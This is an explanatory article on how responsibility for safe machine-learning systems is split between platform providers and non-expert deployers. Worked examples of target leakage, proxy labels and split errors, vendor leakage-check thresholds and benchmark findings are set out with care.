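# Dividing safety responsibility between AI platform providers and non-expert deployers

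## Who builds, who supplies the tools, and what goes wrong

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For most of its history, it required people who could code and knew some statistics. Since the 2010s, a growing number of companies have sold tools that handle the technical part, so a shop manager or a hospital administrator can now build a prediction model, a chatbot or a complete app through a website.

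The platform provider is the company that supplies the tool. A non-expert deployer is a person or organisation without machine-learning expertise that builds or customises a system on the platform and puts it to use. Some of these systems predict badly, show private records to strangers or help fraudsters, and people disagree about whether the provider or the deployer should have prevented this.

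"Provider" and "deployer" also have specific legal meanings under the EU AI Act. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for anything other than private purposes. A dental practice that builds a chatbot and offers it to patients under the practice's name can therefore be a provider, even if it has no machine-learning expertise.

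### Three ways of building without expertise

In the oldest approach, the user uploads a spreadsheet of past cases and picks the column that the model should learn to predict. An automated model builder, known as AutoML, then selects and trains a model. Truss and Schmitt (2024), in *Human-Centered AI Product Prototyping with No-Code AutoML*, count DataRobot, founded in 2012, among the early leaders. H2O and Google followed in 2017 and 2018, and Microsoft and Amazon later added their own versions. Vendors aimed these tools at people who could not code, but Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, cite studies in which most users were still expert data scientists.

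The second way starts from a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can already write and answer questions. The simplest way to customise it is to give it instructions. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes chatbots that a user sets up by writing instructions on tone, goals and limits, uploading reference files and switching on tools such as web search. A letting agent could upload the tenants' handbook, add a paragraph of instructions and have a working assistant the same afternoon, without writing any code. This leaves the underlying model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains it further on the customer's own examples so that it produces a particular style or kind of answer more reliably.

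OpenAI is now closing both products. It plans to move custom GPTs to "plugins", which will still let users customise with instructions, files and connected apps. The standard retirement date for custom GPTs on its Enterprise plan is December 11, 2026. OpenAI says its remaining fine-tuning customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, but their existing fine-tuned models will run until it retires the underlying models.

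In the newest method, "vibe coding", a user describes an app in plain language and an AI writes the code (Fortune, 2025). Lovable, a Stockholm company, is one of the largest vibe-coding platforms. It generates an app's pages, the program behind them and the database. Since September 2025 it has also offered to run the app, with hosting, databases, storage and login built in, according to the investor research site Sacra. One company can thus write the app, host it and hold its data. Lovable itself builds on Anthropic's model Claude (Anthropic, *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*), so a platform provider can also be another provider's customer.

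Agents, which carry out a task in several steps by operating other software, work in much the same way. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*, a user describes a workflow the team handles often, ChatGPT helps define the steps, connect the tools and test the setup, and the agent can then keep running while the user is away. The suggested uses in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* include scoring sales leads and checking suppliers for sanctions exposure and financial trouble, which are judgments with consequences for the people and firms being assessed.

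Lovable alone had close to 8 million users in November 2025, according to a talk by its chief executive (Çıtak, 2025, *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*). A year later its customers were starting 1.2 million projects a week, according to its head of growth (Verna, 2026, *How did Lovable grow so fast?*). In Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of builders described their roles as non-technical. These are the company's own numbers, and a "project" may be an experiment that its maker quickly abandoned. Still, the apps together receive more than a billion visits a month, so many of them have real users.

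Large organisations are in this population too. Microsoft says that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 have active agents built with its low-code and no-code tools, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q2 2026*. At Banco Popular, business teams built their own tools for managing operational risk (Microsoft, 2026). Management often doesn't choose the platform, and may not have heard of it when the firm becomes a deployer. Lovable's chief executive told Fortune that most of its corporate business begins with one employee who tries the product and then brings it to work.

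### One prediction project, step by step

Of the three ways, using a table has the longest history and the clearest division of labour. RapidMiner, one of the older platforms, teaches users with the example of a phone company that wants to predict which customers will cancel their subscriptions. The example covers a whole project.

The user first chooses the target by selecting a column in the company's table, which has a row for each past customer. Here, the user selects the column recording whether each customer cancelled. This takes one click and determines what every later step optimises. The platform will learn to predict whichever column the user selects, whether or not it captures what the company cares about.

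The platform and the user share the work of preparing data, with the platform handling mechanical tasks such as filling gaps and turning words into numbers. Qlik, which sells data-analysis software, makes the user responsible for labelling the data correctly, cleaning it, checking it again after import, and making sure it contains no information that the model will not have in real use. Default settings also matter a good deal. The model builder from Databricks trains on every column unless the user unticks it, so a user who does not know why a column should be excluded will leave it in.

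The platform does almost all of the training. Alteryx's *Auto Model* runs at least every family of model that suits the problem, and a longer search tries further variants. Thys and colleagues built a prototype for novices that instead uses one dependable method with fixed settings. They argue that a beginner's first experiment does not need peak performance. The prototype's users choose only the input columns and the target. All 24 people in the trial got a working model, including eight who had never trained one before.

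The platform then runs a held-out test, in which the finished model scores rows that were kept out of training and the platform compares those scores with what actually happened. Testing on the training rows would be misleading, because a model that had only memorised last year's customers would look perfect on them. The user may have a small part in this. Alteryx lets the customer enter the percentage of rows to hold back, while Databricks makes the split itself.

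Platforms report the result in several measures, and a common one is AUC (short for "area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose that the held-out rows contain four customers. Ana and Ben cancelled; Cara and Dev stayed. The model gave Ana a risk score of 0.9, Ben 0.4, Cara 0.6 and Dev 0.2. There are four ways to pair someone who left with someone who stayed:

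| Left | Stayed | Did the model rank the leaver higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 0.9 | Cara, 0.6 | Yes |
| Ana, 0.9 | Dev, 0.2 | Yes |
| Ben, 0.4 | Cara, 0.6 | No |
| Ben, 0.4 | Dev, 0.2 | Yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is more useful than plain accuracy when the outcome is rare. If 5 customers in 100 cancel, a program that always predicts "will stay" is right 95% of the time but useless. Its AUC is 0.5, because all the customers are tied and a tie counts as half. But AUC depends only on order. Halving all four scores in the example leaves it at 0.75, although the predicted risks are then half what they were. Like any score from a held-out test, AUC describes performance on the uploaded table, because the held-out customers come from the same records, with the same columns and target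 as the rest.

Deployment means using the model on customers who have not yet decided. The platform again handles the technical side. The prototype by Thys and colleagues records which columns the model needs and builds the entry form automatically. The user decides whether the model is good enough to go live. BDB's *AutoML*, the manual of a smaller platform, tells customers to validate both performance and business fit before they release anything, and warns that automation does not replace evaluation, but its readers may not know how to validate a model. The company also has to decide how to act on a score of 0.7, perhaps by calling the customer to offer a discount.

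Monitoring, the last step, is the easiest to skip. The patterns a model learned last year can stop holding when prices rise or a competitor opens. A platform can detect that the incoming data differ from the training data, but only the phone company finds out who cancelled. Even that record can mislead, because a customer who was predicted to cancel but stayed because of the discount will look like a false alarm. The pipeline that Thys and colleagues propose for novices ends at deployment, with no monitoring stage.

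A platform can also change the model behind a customised chatbot after its builder has tested it. When OpenAI retires a model, for example, it switches the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one. A person who sets up an agent to score sales leads has built a prediction system without choosing a target column or seeing how it performs on held-out data.

### Four kinds of failure

Leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested with information it won't have when it makes real predictions. Qlik's *Data leakage* gives the example of a firm that wants to predict whether a sale will close, using a table of past deals that includes a column for commissions paid. Firms pay commission after a sale closes, so the column nearly gives away the answer for past deals but is empty for open ones. The model therefore scores very well on past deals but lacks the information it relied on when it predicts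 new ones. Qlik tells users to be suspicious of very high scores, of one column that matters far more than the others, and of a held-out score well below the training score. The third sign would not appear in the commission example, because the held-out deals also include the commission column.

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used as the prediction target because nobody recorded the quantity of interest. The phone company may want to find its unhappy customers, but its table records only cancellations, so an unhappy customer tied to a two-year contract counts as a satisfied one in the training data. The held-out test cannot reveal this error because it checks predictions against the same column.

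Misuse occurs when someone uses a platform to build something harmful or something its rules forbid. For example, to collect passwords, a person might ask an app builder for a page that looks like a bank's login screen. The resulting app works as its maker intended.

Data exposure means that people can read private data they should not see. For example, the secretary of a tennis club asks for a booking app and gets one with a calendar and a members' login. Despite the login, anyone who sends the database the right request can get the full list of names and phone numbers. The secretary tests the app by booking a court, which works but does not reveal the problem. Newspapers tend to call this a data leak, but it is a separate problem from leakage and can occur in an app with no prediction model.

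### Who knows what

Preventing these failures takes knowledge that neither party has in full. Qlik's list of suspect columns for the sales project also includes the "stage" of the deal. This column is legitimate if it records the stage each deal had reached when a prediction would have been useful. It leaks if staff overwrote it as the deal progressed, because it then ends up as "won" or "lost". The platform provider knows that columns like this cause trouble, because the error is common, but it cannot tell from a heading when staff entered the data. The sales manager knows when they entered it but has no reason to think the timing matters.

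Knowledge is divided in a similar way with the tennis club's app. Lovable or a competitor knows that a database needs rules about who may read what. The secretary knows that the members' phone numbers are private and the court timetable is not, but never looks at the code. A platform provider can narrow this gap in knowledge by choosing a cautious default setting or by adding a guardrail, which is an automatic check or block. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that users of OpenAI's agents decide which tools and data an agent may use and when it must ask permission, while built-in safeguards are meant to stop prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in a web page or message acts as a command to the agent.

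The pattern has exceptions. In misuse, the deployer conceals the purpose, and the platform provider can judge only from the request and the finished page. Deployers of custom GPTs may not know what happens in their own setting, because OpenAI does not let builders read users' conversations with their chatbots. A letting agent whose assistant misstates the notice period will find out only if a tenant complains.

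The tenant, the tennis player and the phone customer usually deal only with the deployer. They have signed nothing with the platform provider and may never learn its name or that of the company that supplies its model. If the tennis club's membership list leaks, members will complain to the club secretary, who built the app by describing it in a few sentences and cannot read its code.

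## Why leakage and wrong labels pass the usual tests

A held-out test catches a model that has only memorised its training cases. But most leakage, and every badly chosen target, is a fault in the whole table, so the training rows and the held-out rows share it. A model that depends on the fault scores well on both.

### When an input is legitimate

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". For predictions about the future, a column is a legitimate input only if, for every customer in the table, its value reached the company's records by the time the company will want that customer's prediction. Practitioners call a breach of this condition target leakage.

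A spreadsheet normally stores a value without recording when it was entered, so nobody can tell from the heading alone whether a column such as the "stage" of a deal leaks. Kaufman and colleagues want whoever collects the data to tag each value with its legitimacy as it comes in, so that the model learns only from information that would have been available at prediction time. They also offer ways to detect leakage when the modeller had no control over data collection, as when a platform provider receives a finished table.

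People often shorten the condition to "no time machine". *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2024) argues that this is too simple for clinical models, and that developers should also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. Cadence also matters in lending. A lender that predicts each month which late payers will never pay may use last month's phone calls to them, but a lender deciding on a new application has no such calls.

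A column can also meet the time condition and still not be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, discuss a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure and used blood-pressure drugs as an input. A doctor would not have that information about a new patient, and a doctor who did have it would not need the prediction.

### The collections call

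Suppose a lender has a table of 1,000 old loans, 100 of which defaulted. One column gives the date of a collections call. Staff called 60 of the defaulters, always after the default, and the column is blank for everyone else. The lender uploads the table to an automated model builder and selects "defaulted" as the target.

The platform holds back 200 rows. If they have the same proportions as the whole table, they include 20 defaulters, 12 of them with a call date. A model that has learned only that a call date means default will flag just those 12 loans. It finds 60% of the defaulters, raises no false alarms and classifies 192 of the 200 loans (96%) correctly. Its AUC is 0.80, because the 12 flagged loans rank above all the repaid loans and the other eight defaulters tie with the repaid loans (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5).

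The lender then scores new applicants. Their loans do not exist yet, so the collections-call column is blank in every row and the model cannot use it to identify defaulters. The AUC falls to 0.5. Accuracy, a poor guide when the outcome is rare, falls only to 90%.

The column also causes errors where it is blank. Of the 940 old loans with no call, 40 defaulted, or 4.3%. A model trained on this table learns to associate a blank with a risk of about 4%, and the column is blank for every applicant. The lender will expect about 43 defaults from 1,000 new loans and get about 100, so any interest rate it sets from these scores will be too low.

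A larger or more careful test would not expose the problem. The test estimates how well the model does on loans as the lender finally recorded them, but the lender needs to know how well it does on loans as they look on the day of application. Testing on 10,000 old loans would give the same 60% with a smaller margin of error. An AUC of 0.80 is also too low to raise suspicion. Jacobs (2026) found in *A prior-free blind detection of information leakage from model predictions* that detection from a model's outputs alone fails in cases like this, where the leak looks the same as a legitimately stronger predictor.

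Some leaking columns look harmless. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes that the hospital finalises only after discharge, and got an AUC of about 0.97. The codes for brain death and palliative care were obvious leaks, but one of the models also relied heavily on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians who take the trouble to record such a minor injury are probably looking after a stable patient.

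The way someone assembles a table can also leak the label. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes data in which mostly positive and mostly negative cases came from separate sources and received patient numbers in sequence, so a low number predicted the disease. A lender makes the same mistake by pasting a sheet of defaulted loans above a sheet of repaid ones and then numbering the rows.

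### Faults in the split

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Several arise when a table is split into training and test rows, a step that software performs on most platforms.

The simplest form of leakage is overlap between the training and test data. If the same loan appears twice, one copy can land in each, so the model has effectively seen the answer before the test. Balancing a table by copying its rare cases has the same effect if it happens before the split. Related rows are harder to spot because they need not be identical. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that put different images from the same patient in the training and test data. The model was meant to predict gene mutations in new patients, but it was tested on patients whose other images were in the training data. For the phone company, the equivalent would be a household with three lines split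 between training and test.

Reusing the test set causes a different kind of error. Suppose a platform tries 200 models on a balanced test of 100 rows, and each model guesses at random, independently of the others. Each gets about 50 right on average, but the best will typically get about 64 by luck. If the platform picks that model and reports its test score, the customer sees 64% accuracy for a model that is no better than chance. Choosing input columns by their performance on the whole table inflates the score in the same way. The platform can avoid this by making these choices on one set of rows and keeping another set for a single final test. Ramadan and colleagues did this, splitting their data into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the test.

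Dated rows need a further precaution. Kapoor and Narayanan's rule is that the test set should contain nothing dated earlier than the training set. If a competitor cut its prices in June and many of the phone company's customers left that month, a random split would put some of those customers in training and some in the test. The model would learn that accounts active in June are at risk and would score well on the held-out June customers, although nobody forecasting in May could have known this. Training on January to May and testing on June onwards would give the company a lower but more realistic score.

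Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, treats this as a property that can be proved of a whole data pipeline, with trading systems as the main example. The system's decision at any moment must stay the same however information from later dates is changed. Fonseca says that existing detectors check only one channel at a time, and that finding no leak does not certify that there is none. Such a proof would require knowing when each piece of information became available, so the missing a is a problem here too.

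### A perfect score

Splitting the data carefully into training and test sets doesn't prevent target leakage. Paz (2025), in *When Administrative Networks Fail*, tried to predict which of 1,343 civil engineering students at an Argentine public university would drop out, using only data the university had by the end of their third semester. Paz tested each model on entry years left out of its training, which is stricter than a random split. The first models scored 1.00 on both AUC and F1 in every round. F1 combines the share of real dropouts found with the share of alarms that were right.

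Because real student records do not allow perfect prediction, Paz audited the inputs and found two columns containing information from after the third semester. "Cursando" showed whether a student was still enrolled. None of the students it marked as enrolled had dropped out, and 89.3% of the others had. "Egreso" showed whether a student had graduated. The study counted anyone who left without graduating as a dropout, so the two columns together nearly restated the target. Holding out entire entry years did not reveal the leakage, because every year had both columns.

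Without them, the AUC was still 0.978 and the F1 score 0.941. Paz's ranking of the inputs gives some reason to doubt these very high scores. The most influential remaining column is "LastActivityDate", with about three times the weight of the next. If the university froze that date at the end of the third semester, it is a legitimate warning sign, because a student who has done nothing since the first semester may well be leaving. If a later export overwrote it, dropouts' dates would stop early while other students' dates kept advancing, and the column would be a weaker version of the enrolment flag. Paz says that all the features respect the three-semester limit but does not discuss this one, and its name fits either case.

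Experienced researchers make these mistakes often. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 studies that used a well-known hospital database to predict events within a single admission, 37 of which used diagnosis codes from that same admission, although the database's documentation warns against it. Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list of affected papers, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list collects reports of errors, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Narayanan says there that his own applied work has had several such failures.

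### The recorded outcome and the one that matters

Removing leaked inputs does not fix a proxy label, because the problem is in the target. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides building a prediction model into two steps. In the measurement step, someone chooses a recorded quantity to represent the outcome of interest, such as the cost of care to represent medical need. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict that quantity. Held-out data can check only the prediction step. Choosing a target column in an automated model builder is a measurement step, though the user may not realise it.

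The phone company in the earlier example wants to find unhappy customers but has a record only of cancellations. If two such companies had identical tables, each with 1,000 customers and the same 100 cancellations, the same software would build the same model for both, and it would get the same test score, say 5% of customers wrong.

At company A, the 100 customers who cancelled were exactly the 100 who were unhappy, and the model is wrong about whether a customer was unhappy in 5% of cases. At company B, 250 customers were unhappy, but 200 of them were stuck in contracts and only 50 cancelled. Another 50 customers were content but cancelled because they moved abroad. Even a perfect forecast of cancellations at company B would find only 50 of the 250 unhappy customers, and half of the customers it flagged would be content.

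Let e be the share of customers whose record the model predicts wrongly, and g the share whose record disagrees with the outcome of interest. The model's error on the outcome of interest then lies between the difference of e and g and their sum. At company B, g is 25%, so the error lies between 20% and 30%. The test measures e, but the table gives no information about g. Since the two tables are identical, no calculation on them could distinguish company A from company B.

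Some targets are human judgments, such as a manager's ratings of staff. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats such a label as the true value plus errors from three sources: the difficulty of the case, the lasting habits of the person judging, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. Tiredness makes labels erratic, which lowers the score on a held-out test and so gives some warning. But if one manager always marks down part-timers, the model learns to do the same, and its score doesn't drop because the same manager rated the held-out rows.

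*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports that professional data scientists also adjust their target until it seems a good enough stand-in, weighing its validity against other considerations, including how well a model can predict it. An easily predicted target can therefore get a better held-out score than a more meaningful one.

### Five sources of bias in the target

Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" to mean systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the one in the data, and they identify five sources. The gap in the phone company example is one of these, outcome measurement error, which can affect any prediction task. Others arise only when past decisions could have changed the outcome, as in lending, medicine and teaching.

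Intervention effects can make labels misleading. For example, a school wants to know which pupils would fail without tutoring, but its records include pupils who passed because they had a tutor. A model trained on those records learns to rate similar pupils as low risk and may steer tutoring away from them. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models underestimated the risk for the high-risk people who would have benefited most from help.

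Lending illustrates the rest. A lender knows who defaulted only among the people it lent to, so it has no outcome for anyone it refused. Guerdan and colleagues call this selective labels. Selection bias enters when the lender's past choices depended on the type of applicant. If it turned away most self-employed people, its records contain few of them, and the model may do badly on the next self-employed applicant. Confounding occurs when something outside the table influenced both the decision and the outcome. Perhaps loan officers approved some applicants with poor paperwork after an impressive interview, and those people repaid. The table then links poor paperwork to repayment but omits the interview, so statistical corrections cannot fully fix the problem.

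Researchers often do not address these problems. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of predictions, and 66 assumed that the recorded outcome was the one of interest and that decisions did not affect it.

They recommend several checks on the measurement step. One is to train the model on one recorded outcome and see how well it predicts others that experts think are related. The phone company could train on cancellations and check the scores against complaints and survey answers. Agreement would support the choice of target but not prove it right. In a second check, the Oracle Test from earlier research on child welfare, people imagine a model that predicts the chosen column perfectly and list what would still worry them.

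### Who could detect each failure

The platform already has everything it needs to detect several of the errors in the split, but it has almost nothing that would help it detect a bad target.

| Failure | What would expose it | Who has that information | Could software get it by asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rows in training and test | The rows themselves | Platform provider | No need to ask |
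| Several rows about one person | Which column identifies a person | Deployer | Yes, with one question |
| Model chosen by its test score | A record of the models tried | Platform provider | No need to ask, if all the trials ran on the platform |
| Random split of dated rows | Whether the model will predict later cases | Deployer, though a date column is a strong hint | Yes, with one question |
| Target leakage | When staff enter or change each value | Whoever keeps the records | Partly; the person answering may not know |
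| Recorded outcome differs from the one that matters | What the deployer wants the prediction for | Deployer | Partly; the software cannot check the answer |
| Past decisions shaped the outcome | How staff decided and whom they refused | Deployer's staff, in part from memory | Partly; some of it may be lost |

To catch target leakage, Qlik suggests on a help page that users consider whether they will have the same information when they want to make a prediction. A sales manager will honestly but wrongly say yes about the "stage" column, since every open deal has a stage, and may not think to mention that it ends up as "won" or "lost". A better question is "Can anyone change this value after the outcome is known?" Nobody will answer it carefully for 200 columns, but the platform can identify the few columns the model relies on most and ask only about those.

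Hospital records carry a flag for conditions present on admission, which can mislead developers into thinking that a diagnosis was available early. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders assign the flag after they have assigned the diagnosis codes. They advise developers to fix the moment of prediction in advance, use the time at which the system stored each value, and ask clinicians what staff knew by then. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form on which researchers argue in writing that their model has no leakage. They accept that the form cannot stop anyone making false claims. Many non-expert deployers also could not construct the argument it requires.

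A platform could rely less on the user's understanding by asking for a second file of cases whose outcome is still unknown. The lender would upload this week's applications. The collections column has entries for 6% of old loans and none of the new ones, and software can detect that difference without knowing what a collections call is. The check would also flag the stage column in the sales table, since no open deal has the stage "won". It would work less well for a column like the students' last activity date, because dates differ between old and new cases anyway.

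A second file will not reveal a badly chosen target, but a platform could turn the Oracle Test into a question for anyone, such as "If the model predicted this column perfectly, would you have what you need?" The phone company's manager might well realise that a perfect forecast of cancellations would miss every unhappy customer with two years left on a contract. The software can't check the answer, and a manager who answers no may not have a better column. The company could survey a few hundred customers about their satisfaction and use the answers as the target, but it would have to pay for the survey and finish some weeks later than planned.

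## Controlled tests of model-building tools and their checks

Several platforms check for target leakage without asking the user anything. They score each column on how well it alone predicts the target and treat a very high score as a sign of leakage.

### Thresholds on a single column

DataRobot's *Data quality checks* gives the fullest description of such a check. After the user picks a target, DataRobot scores the importance of every column using normalised Gini. It warns the user about columns that score above 0.85 but keeps them, and it removes columns that score above 0.975 before training its models. Removal is on by default, but it does not apply when the user has made their own list of columns.

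DataRobot's *Optimization metrics* converts AUC to Gini as 2 × AUC − 1, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. DataRobot's warning therefore starts at an AUC of 0.925 and removal at 0.9875.

Driverless AI, a model builder from H2O, checks for leakage by default. It first trains a model on the whole table to find the columns that matter, then builds a small model on each of those alone. *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI* lists AUC thresholds of 0.95 for detection, 0.8 for notifying the user about a column and 0.999 for dropping it. One AI, a tool from One Model, trains a separate model on every column. It drops columns with an AUC above 0.85 and keeps those between 0.70 and 0.85 but labels them "Suspicious". Customers can change both thresholds.

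Qlik relies partly on users to answer questions such as "Will the record be the same in 30 days?" According to Qlik's *Intelligent model optimization*, its software may also drop columns with suspected target leakage during training, but Qlik's help pages give no threshold for dropping them.

The lender's collections-call column, which is certainly a leak, shows what these numbers mean in practice. Let t be the share of defaulters with an entry in the column and f the share of repaid loans with one. Now pick one defaulter and one repaid loan at random. The column ranks the pair correctly if only the defaulter has an entry, which happens with probability t(1 − f). It ties them if both or neither have one, with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f), and a tie counts as half. The sum simplifies to:

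AUC = (1 + t − f) / 2, and Gini = t − f.

Staff called 60 of the 100 defaulters and nobody else, so t is 0.6 and f is 0. The column has an AUC of 0.80 and a Gini of 0.60. None of the three tools would remove it. DataRobot would not flag it, and One AI would label it suspicious. In Driverless AI it falls exactly on the notification threshold, so a difference of a few rows would determine whether the user is notified.

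The calculation assumes that the software scores the whole table or a representative sample, and that Driverless AI rates the column as important enough to test. The AUC is the same whether the software uses the dates of the calls or only whether a call was made, because every entry belongs to a defaulter and the order among them has no effect.

The formula also gives the share of defaulters that staff would need to have called, with no calls to anyone else, before each tool reacted:

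| Tool | Reaction | AUC threshold | Defaulters called |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | Labels the column, keeps it | 0.70 | 40% |
| Driverless AI | Notifies the user | 0.80 | 60% |
| One AI | Drops the column | 0.85 | 70% |
| DataRobot | Warns, keeps the column | 0.925 | 85% |
| Driverless AI | Detection threshold | 0.95 | 90% |
| DataRobot | Removes the column | 0.9875 | 97.5% |
| Driverless AI | Drops the column | 0.999 | 99.8% |

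Lower thresholds would catch more leaks but also remove good columns. Suppose the phone company records which customers have asked for the code they need to move their number to another network. If 75% of the customers who later cancel have asked for it, compared with 2% of the rest, the column's AUC is 0.865. The column is legitimate because the company has this information when it makes its predictions. One AI would drop this column by default and keep the lender's leaking column.

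Even a blatant leak, such as the enrolment column that Paz removed from the data on engineering students, may get no more than a warning. By Paz's figures, that column has a t of 1 and, if half of all the students dropped out, an f of about 0.12, which makes the AUC 0.94. One AI would drop the column. DataRobot would warn about it and Driverless AI would notify the user, but both would still train with it unless the user stepped in.

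Leaks can also be spread over several columns. Suppose the lender sent a solicitor's letter to the 40 defaulters whom nobody had called. The call and letter columns together identify every defaulter, but the letter column alone has a Gini of only 0.40. DataRobot's score assesses each column separately, so it does not detect combinations, as staff explain in *Features and data*. A second check would help here, because the finished model would get a perfect score, and DataRobot's *Target Leakage* tells users to investigate any model that is perfect or nearly so.

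How a table stores a column can also affect whether a tool flags it. DataRobot's staff discuss a student on one of the company's courses who converted a column of model numbers from a numeric type to a category. The converted column scored 0.8501 and the software flagged it, though it had not flagged the numeric version. The conversion did not change when the values were recorded.

Driverless AI has a further check that resembles the second file of undecided cases discussed earlier. If the customer uploads a separate test file, the software trains a model to predict which file each row came from, and a column that separates the files well suggests that something changed between them. This check would miss the collections column, which has entries for 6% of old loans and no new applications. By the same formula, that column separates the two files with an AUC of 0.53, whereas H2O's example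 of a worrying value is 0.9 and the default threshold for dropping a column is 0.999. An ordinary significance test on the same files would find the problem. If new applicants had call dates as often as old borrowers, the chance that none of 200 applicants had one would be about four in a million.

DataRobot tells customers that finding target leakage takes "substantial domain expertise" and that no method is 100% accurate. Customers without that expertise are the most likely to depend on the automatic check.

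### How much each mistake adds to the score

Single-column checks do not cover mistakes in splitting the table or choosing the model, most of which happen inside the platform's own software. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how much such mistakes inflate the AUC on 2,047 public tables with a yes/no target. The typical table had about 1,900 rows and 18 columns.

For each table, Roth ran a correct procedure and a copy of it with one deliberate mistake. Both used five-fold cross-validation, in which the software splits the rows into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. Both runs used the same rows, folds and random seed, which fixes the software's random choices, so the mistake accounts for the difference in AUC. Roth also found that changing only the seed of a random forest, a model that averages many decision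 trees, moved its AUC by about 0.003, so smaller effects mean little.

Roth found that fitting a scaler on all the data had no measurable effect on the score, although textbooks warn against it. A scaler puts columns such as age and income on a common scale, and if it uses the average of every row, including the test rows, some information about the test rows leaks into training. Across nine tests of this kind of preprocessing, the largest inflation of the score was 0.001, and a chain of three such mistakes lowered the score by 0.007.

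Choosing a model by its test scores had a much larger effect. When Roth picked the best of ten model configurations this way, the reported AUC was 0.040 higher on average than when picking one at random, and it was higher in 92% of the tables. Part of that gain is real, because the best-scoring model is often better than a random one. Roth estimates that luck, which inflates the reported score, accounts for about 90% of the gain at 2,000 rows but only about 10% at 10,000 rows, where the gain is nearly as large. The estimate assumes that differences between runs with different seeds are pure luck, which Roth did not check separately.

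A random split of dated rows is harder to study, because few public tables have real dates. Roth found 14 outside finance and compared a random split with one that trained on earlier rows and tested on later ones, using the same amount of training data in each. The random split inflated the AUC by 0.023 on average, though only 57% of the tables showed any inflation. Fraud data had the largest gap, 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions, but this shrank to 0.013 on the full set of 284,000. On 92 tables of currency prices, which have no exploitable pattern over time, the average effect was −0.006. The 0.023 average therefore applies to tables whose patterns change over time, and it is based on very few of them.

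*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used the same paired design in a smaller benchmark of 600 comparisons (five mistakes × eight tables × three kinds of model × five random splits). Scaling again had no effect, and neither did filling in missing values with a median that included the test rows.

The largest effect came from target encoding, a common way to turn categories into numbers. For example, a platform might replace each customer's postcode with the share of customers there who cancelled. If it calculates that share before splitting the table into training and test data, each test customer's outcome becomes part of that customer's input. Sharma added a meaningless random category to every table, so any gain had to come from this leak. The AUC of a simple model rose by 0.059 with about two rows per category and by 0.006 with 50. The gain was smaller with 50 rows because each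 row's outcome was a much smaller part of the average.

| Mistake | Roth, change in AUC | Sharma, change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with all rows | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Target encoding with all rows | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Choosing columns with all rows | +0.001; +0.018 where columns number more than a tenth of rows | +0.019, after adding many noise columns |
| Copies of test rows in the training data | +0.013 to +0.026, with 10% copied | +0.015, with 20% copied |
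| Picking the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 | Not tested |
| Random split of dated rows | +0.023, on 14 tables | Not tested |

The two studies agree closely where they overlap. Sharma's evidence is weaker, since some of the tables are small teaching datasets on which a clean model already scores above 0.98 and has little room to improve. Sharma also added the noise columns and the random category to isolate each mechanism. Roth develops a software package designed to prevent these mistakes, but used other software for the experiments.

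The results suggest that correct scaling protects users from very little, though it takes no extra effort and a platform provider should keep it. It matters more that the provider sets aside one set of rows that is never used to choose between models, computes target encodings only from training rows, removes repeated rows before splitting the data, and asks whether the rows are in date order. Only the question about dates needs the customer's help, so the provider can make the other steps the default.

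Margins of error can also be unreliable. Roth computed 95% confidence intervals from the five cross-validation folds in the most common way and compared them with each model's score on a large set of held-out rows. The intervals contained that score only about 55% of the time. Wider intervals, based on the full spread between the folds, contained it about 87% of the time. A customer who compares two models using the usual intervals will often see a difference where there is none.

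All these effects are much smaller than the fall from 0.80 to 0.50 in the loan example. Neither benchmark includes columns that staff fill in after the outcome, and Roth's collection has few of the medical and financial records in which such columns are common.

### Agents that choose their own columns

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, tested that case directly, using software that works more like the newest platforms. The task is to predict, when patients arrive at a hospital, whether they will die there. The main version uses artificial patients, of whom about 8% die. The researchers generated three columns (length of stay, procedures, and complications that arose after admission) from the outcome, so they knew that these columns leaked it. They tuned the strength of the leak to match an earlier study of real hospital records.

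The researchers began with a simple optimiser that contains no language model. It starts with no columns and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the AUC on validation rows, which are kept apart for comparing models. It selected all three leaking columns in all ten runs, usually adding the first at the second or third step. All four small language models that the researchers ran on their own machines also selected leaking columns.

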